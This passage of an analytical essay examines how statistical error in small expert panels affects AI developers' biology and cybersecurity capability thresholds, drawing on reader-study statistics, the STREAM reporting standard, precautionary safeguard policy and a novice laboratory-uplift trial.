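*μ* + *τᵢ* + *Rⱼ* + (*τR*)*ᵢⱼ* + *εᵢⱼ*

Here *μ* is an overall level, *τᵢ* is the effect of the scan type, and *Rⱼ* is the reader's general skill. The fourth term allows some readers to benefit more than others from a given scan type. The last term is error, which includes chance variation in which patients were included. The readers' errors are correlated because they all see the same patients. The method estimates separate correlations for the same reader with different scan types, different readers with the same scan type, and different readers with different scan types.

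The important choice is whether to treat the readers as random or fixed. Treating them as random, meaning as a sample from a wider population, lets the conclusion apply to similar readers elsewhere, while treating them as fixed limits it to the people in the study. Hillis and Schartz show how many more patients the wider conclusion can require, using data from five radiologists who looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of MRI scan. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an AUC difference of 0.05, a new study with five readers would need 126 patients if the readers were fixed and 213 if they were random.

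They recommend at least four readers for a claim about readers in general, and advise researchers with fewer to limit the claim to the people they tested. They also ask researchers to state which population their conclusions cover. By that standard, a threshold with no allowance for sampling error supports a claim only about the experts tested, such as "the model outscored these 12 scientists".

Differences in skill among experts add more error to a comparison of AI with experts than to a comparison of two kinds of scan. When the same radiologists use both kinds of scan, a very skilled radiologist raises both averages, so general skill cancels out of the difference. Hillis and Schartz's program doesn't require the variance of general skill for this design. When a model works alone, its score doesn't depend on the experts' skill, so the full spread of that skill remains in the comparison.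 An AI developer may therefore need more experts than a typical study of two kinds of scan to reach the same precision.

The large PANORAMA study compared AI with radiologists at detecting pancreatic cancer on CT scans. Its registered plan, *The PANORAMA Study Protocol* (Alves, Schuurmans and colleagues), lists measuring the radiologists' baseline as a separate goal from measuring the AI's performance.

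*Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection* (2025) compared an AI with 68 radiologists from 40 centres in 12 countries, who had a median of nine years' experience. The scans came from 391 patients, 144 of whom had pancreatic cancer. The AI's AUC was 0.92 (95 per cent interval 0.89 to 0.94), and the radiologists' average was 0.88 (0.85 to 0.91). The researchers planned to test first whether the AI was at most 0.05 worse than the radiologists, then whether it was better. The AI passed both tests, the second with a p-value of 0.001.

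The overlap between the two intervals doesn't contradict that result. If the two errors were independent, the intervals would imply a p-value of about 0.05. The reported value is much smaller, presumably because the AI and the radiologists assessed the same patients, so part of their error was shared and cancelled out in the comparison. Readers who compare two separate intervals by eye can therefore miss a real difference. If they see an interval only for the AI, they can infer a difference that isn't real.

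Medical summaries also sometimes omit the confidence interval for human performance. A table in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* lists an AUC of 0.840 for one AI system, with a confidence interval of 0.820 to 0.860, but lists the average AUC for 101 radiologists, 0.814, without an interval.

Evaluators can also predict how the model would compare with one new expert. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) estimates how often an AI system would agree with a future qualified reader, instead of treating the past readers' consensus as the truth. This approach suits OpenAI's threshold for novices, because a novice would probably find only one expert to advise them. In the invented example, the model would have about a 75 per cent chance of outscoring a new expert, even though it is not clearly better than the average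 expert.

### How many experts a developer would need

To choose a panel size, a developer has to decide how precise the baseline should be. Suppose the aim is to know where a line near the 80th percentile really stands among all experts, to within five percentile points. For a fixed score, each randomly chosen expert falls either above or below it, so the calculation is the same as for an opinion poll:

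*n* = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246

The 1.96 gives 95 per cent confidence, and 0.8 and 0.2 are the shares of experts below and above the line. A margin of ten percentile points requires 62 experts. By the same formula, OpenAI's panel of 36 virologists gives a margin of about 13 points. The formula is unreliable for panels as small as 12, where the exact range is wide and lopsided.

A developer might reasonably accept less precision. Five percentile points near the 80th percentile correspond to only about two points of test score, if scores follow a bell curve with the virologists' spread. Estimating the 80th-percentile score to within five points of test score would take about 38 experts. Before paying for 246 experts, a developer should check whether a two-point error in test score could change any conclusion.

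In the example report by McCaslin and colleagues, hypothetical experts earn $200 an hour for a test of up to eight hours. If each expert used the full eight hours, 12 experts would cost about $19,000 and 246 would cost about $394,000, before bonuses and recruitment. Longer tasks cost far more. At TasteVal's price per expert attempt, 246 attempts at a single task would cost more than $2 million.

Leading AI companies could afford most of these sums, but the number of specialists is limited. If a threshold refers to a field of 300 people, the required panel falls to about 136, because each person tested represents a larger share of the field. The developer would still have to persuade nearly half of the world's specialists in the field to take the test. Many would decline, and those who accepted might not be typical.

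### Cheaper ways to reduce the error

Within limits, a developer can make up for a small panel with a longer test. In Hillis and Schartz's example that treats readers as a random sample, five readers need 213 patients, six need 170 and eight need 134. Each combination requires between 1,020 and 1,072 readings of each kind of scan, so the total work hardly changes. But with only three readers, even 2,000 patients would not be enough, because adding patients doesn't show how other readers would perform.

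Dividing the questions between groups of experts can be even more efficient. Hillis and Schartz describe designs in which each group of readers sees its own set of patients. The same design would work for an AI developer, provided the model answers every question. The table shows this design applied to the invented example.

| Design | Answers from experts | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|
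| 12 experts, all on the same 150 questions | 1,800 | 4.6 points |
| 12 experts in two groups, each with its own 150 questions | 1,800 | 3.9 points |
| 12 experts, all on the same 300 questions | 3,600 | 3.9 points |
| 24 experts, all on the same 150 questions | 3,600 | 4.0 points |
| 24 experts in two groups, each with its own 150 questions | 3,600 | 3.2 points |

Splitting 300 questions between two groups of experts gives almost the same precision as having every expert answer all 300, and takes half the expert time. The developer still has to pay for all 300 questions. The split works best for estimating averages. For a percentile, each expert should answer as many questions as possible, because short tests exaggerate how much experts differ. The developer would also have to make sure that no expert ranked higher just because their set was easier.

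Developers could also share a panel, using breast screening in England as a model. Staff who read mammograms for the National Health Service also assess standard sets of images in a quality assurance scheme called PERFORMS. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) used assessments from 1,258 of these readers to judge a commercial AI system on 1,200 mammograms. The human results already existed, so the researchers did not have to recruit a panel.

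AI companies already use some of the same tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) found versions of SecureBio's virology test in reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If three developers each paid for 12 experts and combined the results, the panel of 36 would cut the expert part of the variance by two thirds. In the invented example, that would make the eight-point lead clear.

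The companies would have to agree on the questions, the answer format, the time limit and the definition of an expert. They have not done so for the virology test. OpenAI and Google DeepMind tested o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the easier single-answer format, with an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final set. An independent body could hold the questions and run the panel, which would also stop a developer from choosing the baseline after seeing its model's score.

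A shared panel would probably bring together experts who had answered different questions. *Docs are ROCs* (2020) shows how to combine such results, using radiologists who had each read a different set of mammograms. It treats each radiologist as a small study and pools the results with a random-effects model, which separates real variation between radiologists from the noise in each one's result. Radiologists who read few mammograms therefore have less influence on the average.

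Another approach estimates the experts' skill and the questions' difficulty together. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer is

1/(1 + *e*⁻⁽ˢ⁻ᵈ⁾)

where *s* is the expert's skill and *d* is the question's difficulty. An expert whose skill equals the difficulty has an even chance, and one who is a unit more skilled has a 73 per cent chance. Suppose one virologist scores 40 per cent on a hard set of questions and another scores 55 per cent on an easier set. If the second set is easier by 0.6 units, the two virologists are about equally skilled.

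To tell whether a higher score reflects easier questions or stronger experts, the developer needs both groups to answer some of the same questions, such as a shared set of 30. Even then, a small panel gives imprecise estimates for individual questions. If 12 people answer a question and the true success rate is 40 per cent, the standard error for that question is 14 points. Estimates for a whole set are much more precise. Developers could not safely make up for a small panel with AI answers, because the questions that are hard for AI models are often different from the ones that are hard for people. The Rasch model also assumes one general skill, which may be wrong for a panel that mixes virologists with protein chemists.

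None of these methods corrects for unrepresentative recruitment.

### The STREAM standard for reporting baselines

Readers can judge a baseline's error only if the developer describes how it tested the experts. STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, has five criteria on human baselines, three for tests that have one and two for tests that don't. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for meeting it in full.

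| Criterion | Minimum | Also required for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Who took the test | Number of people and their qualifications; for experts, their fields and their education or experience | How the developer recruited them, and any likely bias |
| How they scored | Suitable summary statistics | A measure of uncertainty, the reason for choosing those statistics, and any important differences from the model's test |
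| Testing conditions | Time allowed and resources such as internet access | How the developer motivated people, the time they typically spent on a question, and any problems |
| Reason for having no human baseline | A brief justification, such as cost, legal limits or models already far above experts | Supporting details, such as a rough cost |
| Alternative to a human baseline | Another reference point, such as a survey of experts and how it worked | Why the comparison is valid, and its main uncertainties |

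Developers of weaker models may use a leading model's score as the alternative. McCaslin and colleagues warn that repeating this comparison can hide a rise in absolute risk, because the reference model keeps improving too.

The information has to appear in the developer's own report, even if another organisation tested the experts. OpenAI's July 2026 card would lose points under several of these criteria. The tacit-knowledge test would miss the minimum for the first criterion because the card does not give the size of the panel. TroubleshootingBench would get at most half a point for its scores because the line has no measure of uncertainty. It would get no points for testing conditions because the card does not state the experts' time limit.

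STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the test. A developer could earn full credit for a panel of three people from one laboratory if it described the panel candidly and reported a very wide interval. McCaslin and colleagues say that developers should ideally calculate the required panel size in advance, but they don't require this for credit. They also ask for the uncertainty in the human and model scores separately. When the humans and the model answer the same questions, those two intervals are not enough to calculate the uncertainty of the difference between the scores, so a future version could usefully ask for that uncertainty too.

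Reed and colleagues, who had all helped write the standard, used it to grade the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, published in spring 2025. Two graders usually assessed each test separately, then all three researchers settled the final grades, and the companies had a chance to object. Sixteen of 23 criteria were at least partly met by one or more of the reports, but individual tests scored much lower. OpenAI's write-up of ProtocolQA at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, and the best score for any test in the Gemini report was 5 of 19.

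On the virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its model but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. None of the three reports therefore included enough information to compare the model with experts while accounting for error in both scores.

Reed and colleagues then added published expert scores to Google DeepMind's chart of six tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. However, the virology comparison is biased in Gemini's favor, because the experts had to identify every correct statement while Gemini had to pick only one.

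The graded reports are now more than a year old, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed. Newer projects monitor reporting more broadly. Future of Life Institute (2025) notes whether developers describe human baselines in their system cards, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026) measures how complete the reporting is across a growing collection of published results. Neither can recover expert scores that a developer keeps private.

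The most useful addition to a system card would be a grid with a row for each expert, a column for each question, and a 1 or 0 for each answer. For TroubleshootingBench, that is at most 1,872 digits. If the grid also had a row for each run of the model, anyone could calculate the uncertainty of the difference between the model's score and the experts' average, median or 80th percentile. The grid would not reveal the questions or the experts' names.

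## Whether baseline uncertainty should change the decision

A developer could accept that its expert line is uncertain and still see no reason to act differently. The argument that the uncertainty matters has four premises:

1. The line is an estimate of how experts in general would score.
2. The error in that estimate is large.
3. Some models score so close to the line that the error could put them on either side.
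4. A model's safeguards depend on which side it lands.

Together, these premises imply that how well a company protects a dangerous model can depend on luck in recruiting a dozen experts, which would make the threshold an unreliable trigger for safeguards. But each premise faces a serious objection.

### Whether the line is an estimate at all

A company can treat an expert baseline as a rule instead of an estimate. OpenAI, for example, could promise to act whenever a model scores above 36.4 per cent on TroubleshootingBench, whatever another 12 scientists would have scored. Like a speed limit, the threshold would then have no measurement error, because it wouldn't measure anything.

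Outsiders could then check whether the company kept its promise, but they couldn't judge if it was a good one. OpenAI chose 36.4 per cent because strong experts supposedly score about that. If a larger panel showed that strong experts score 45 per cent, the rule would still be clear, but the company's stated reason for it would no longer hold.

### Reading several tests together

A baseline from 12 experts could easily be off by five points, but developers don't rely on just one baseline. Suppose each of three tests has its own panel of experts, and a model scores below the true 80th-percentile expert on all three by one standard error of the baseline. The model would pass any given test about 16 per cent of the time because the panel happened to be weak, but it would pass at least two of the three only 7 per cent of the time.

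How much this helps depends on the rule for combining results. If one pass were enough to trigger safeguards, this model would trigger them 40 per cent of the time. If the developer required three passes, a model one standard error stronger than the expert would fail to trigger them 40 per cent of the time. OpenAI has not published such a rule.

Extra tests also can't remove an error that all the expert panels share. For example, if every panel was poorly paid and hurried, the thresholds based on their scores are all too low.

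### Scores far above the line

For many current models, the baseline's error is too small to change the decision. Luca Righetti writes in a METR post (2026) that o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. GPT-5.5 later outscored every expert on SecureBio's virology test, and no plausible new panel of virologists would put it below the 80th percentile.

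However, as models improve, their scores have to pass through the range of uncertainty around the baseline, and that is when a developer first has to decide whether the models need stronger safeguards. Smaller models reach the same range later. Developers also replace tests that have become too easy, and models often score below the baseline on the new ones at first, as GPT-6 Astra did on OpenAI's latest tests for the Critical biology threshold.

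### Precaution as a policy

A developer can also apply safeguards before a model has clearly crossed a threshold. OpenAI adopted this policy with ChatGPT agent, and in September 2026 it still described the High classification of GPT-6 Astra as precautionary.

The policy makes sense because one of the two possible mistakes does much more harm than the other. Suppose using safeguards loses one unit of value, and going without them loses 20 units if the model is capable. Safeguards are then worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is capable exceeds 5 per cent.

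The baseline's error still matters, because it determines how far below the line a developer should start to act. If the TroubleshootingBench panel had the same spread of scores as the virologists, its line of 36.4 per cent has a standard error of about 4.5 points. With no other evidence, a model that scores 29 per cent, 7.4 points below the line, has a 5 per cent chance of matching the real 80th-percentile expert. If matching that expert makes a model dangerous, a cautious developer would start to act at 29 per cent instead of 36.4.

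| Panel | Published line | Standard error | Precautionary line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 scientists (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | about 4.5 points | 29% |
| 36 virologists | 31% | about 2.6 points | 27% |

A larger panel allows a smaller margin, so a developer that wants to avoid unnecessary safeguards has a reason to pay for more experts. OpenAI has not published a margin, and it did not define "close" when it argued that ChatGPT agent's predecessors were already close to the threshold. It could therefore become less cautious with its next model without breaking a published rule.

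Precautionary safeguards also sometimes block legitimate scientists, and Righetti expects those refusals to matter more as models become more useful for research. He therefore separates when a company should start building safeguards from when they must work reliably. Recent filters for biological and chemical weapons questions probably took teams of engineers months to develop, and using filters early lets a company reduce false alarms through testing and customer feedback. An imprecise threshold is good enough for deciding when to start building safeguards.

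### When a low score rules a capability out

The error matters more when a developer uses a low score as evidence that a model is safe. OpenAI did so in September 2024 with o1-preview, which it rated "medium" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. At that rating, OpenAI could release the model without the special protections that a "high" rating would have required first. OpenAI argued that creating such weapons requires hands-on laboratory skills that its models could not replace. It was still developing a laboratory study, so it cited three multiple-choice tests instead.

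Righetti examined those tests in a 2024 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. He argued that a test can show that a model can't meaningfully help novices only if the test is clearly easier than giving that help and the model clearly fails it.

| Test | o1-preview | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, multiple choice | 81% | about 79% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 69.1% (near-final version) | Not published at the time |
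| Cloning Scenarios, on planning work with DNA | 39.4% (near-final version) | 60% |

The model did about as well on ProtocolQA as experts with internet access, so it had not clearly failed the test. OpenAI's report left out the expert score, which Righetti took from the test's creators. On the tacit-knowledge test, outsiders had no expert score for comparison. Righetti suspected that the model's 69 per cent might match the experts, because difficult multiple-choice tests often contain questions with disputed answers.

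The expert scores that OpenAI later released suggest he was right. If the questions had not changed, o1-preview had already scored above the 80th-percentile expert's 63 per cent when OpenAI cited the test as evidence that the model could not help a novice enough.

The model trailed the experts by a wide margin only on Cloning Scenarios. The gap was about 21 points, while the model's score had a standard error of up to eight points because the test has just 41 questions. Righetti still did not consider the result conclusive, because the experts had specialised DNA software and typically spent 10 to 60 minutes on a question, while the model had to answer in one go without the software. However, the evidence on tools is mixed. The US AI Safety Institute gave several models DNA software and saw "no clear effect" on this test.

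Testing a model alone may also understate what a person can do with it. Righetti cites earlier OpenAI results on long biology questions, where novices scored 20 to 30 per cent with the internet and 50 to 70 per cent with GPT-4o. The model alone may have scored close to zero. He cautions that OpenAI might have changed the questions or the marking between its reports.

OpenAI later made several of the changes the critique would suggest. It published expert scores for the tacit-knowledge test, rewrote ProtocolQA questions to require written answers, and dropped Cloning Scenarios from its list of biology tests. In July 2025, it also stopped relying on low scores to classify its flagship models below High.

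OpenAI still uses low scores to rule out the Critical biology threshold. It concluded that GPT-6 Astra did not need to be treated as Critical because the model scored below the line on all four current tests. Its reasoning about one test, which involves predicting how mutations affect a well-studied human protein, resembles Righetti's. This task is more constrained than open-ended design, so OpenAI believes that a low score may indicate limited Critical capabilities. The AAV packaging test was the only one on which Astra, like GPT-5.6 Sol, scored close enough to the line that slightly different expert advice could have reversed the result.

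### From written answers to laboratory work

The High biology threshold is about what novices can do with a model, so even a perfectly accurate comparison between the model and experts might be a poor guide to whether the model has reached it. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, makes this point about tests like ProtocolQA. Finding errors planted in published protocols does not show that a model can help somebody fix a failed experiment.

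*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI assistance for novices in biology. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

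Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in. They then had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone towards set goals and had to find their own methods. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks that together represent producing a virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five without it (6.6 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

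The interval is wide because very few participants succeeded. Active Site had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

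Results on the individual tasks were more favourable to AI. The AI group did better on four of the five, with the largest difference in cell culture, where 69 per cent succeeded compared with 55 per cent. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in a statistical model, which they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62, so a modest benefit is plausible and a very large one is unlikely.

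Many experts had expected models to help beginners more, partly because they were doing so well on written tests. Participants could use o3, which outperformed 94 per cent of virologists. A bigger panel of virologists might have changed that figure by a few percentage points, but it would not have shown how little the model helped beginners complete the whole sequence.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Novices seem to benefit much more from AI on work they can do entirely at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet, and even experts.

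### What the participants' records revealed

One explanation for the trial's result is that laboratory work depends on manual skill, which a chatbot can't provide. In November 2026, a team from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND compared participants' conversations with the models against their laboratory notebooks and found that bad advice was also a cause (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*).

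They focused on a planning step that participants could complete at a computer before starting the hands-on part of one task. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have got this step right, but only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested a 21 per cent success rate for the hands-on part.

The notebooks, however, showed that many participants had requested the right materials along with several wrong ones, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 participants had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. That is 41 per cent, about twice the original rate. This is probably an upper estimate for the whole group, because people who planned correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

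The 2025 models often gave wrong advice at the planning step. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. They conclude that a new trial could find a larger benefit, though their analysis does not include novices working with the newer models.

The reanalysis makes written tests look more relevant than the original trial did. If wrong advice held novices back, a test of whether models give correct advice measures part of how much they can help. The reanalysis also means that the 2025 result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The relationship between written scores and practical help can change from one generation of models to the next, even if the expert line stays the same.

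### Where better evidence would help most

Enlarging the expert panel may not be the best use of a developer's resources. Suppose a written test score is typically off by 15 points (an invented figure) as a measure of how much a model helps novices in practice, and the expert baseline adds an independent error of 4.5 points. The combined error is √(15² + 4.5²), or about 15.7 points. Testing every expert in the world would reduce it only to 15. The larger the gap between written tests and laboratory work, the less a developer gains from improving the baseline alone.

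Laboratory trials address that gap directly. According to Righetti, Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for SecureBio's virology test. Money was less of an obstacle than the need for specialised staff and time. A team of four worked on the trial for more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models while it was running. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster written tests run in between.

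In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if AI were later found to give a fivefold benefit. Even with trial results, somebody would still have to make a value judgement about whether that increase, or a smaller one, justifies a given safeguard.

### Decisions that depend on the line

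Whether the expert line needs to be precise depends on what the developer plans to do with the result.

| Decision | How much the line's error matters | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Keep High biology safeguards on a flagship model | Very little | Virology scores are far above the line, and OpenAI's policy is precautionary |
| Remove those safeguards | Little | The developer would need evidence about novices in a laboratory |
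| Release a smaller model with lighter safeguards | A lot, if it scores near the line | A low score may be the main evidence of safety |
| Rule out the Critical biology threshold | Somewhat | Astra was close to one of four lines, all of which rest partly on expert judgement |
| Declare a model Critical for cybersecurity | Very little | The threshold describes attacks the model can carry out |

A capability threshold can be defined without an expert baseline, as in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. During OpenAI's testing, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. This evidence would be just as strong if human hackers turned out to be better than expected. OpenAI still has to judge how many systems count as "many", and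 a model's failure is weak evidence that it lacks the capability unless testers tried hard to get it to succeed.

Error in the threshold matters most when a developer cannot reverse its decision. Righetti's proposal to release models between trials depends on a company being able to tighten safeguards later, which it can do if it runs the model on its own computers. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards. A developer considering such a release should therefore require a score well below the threshold, along with evidence that novices could not get dangerous help from the model in practice.
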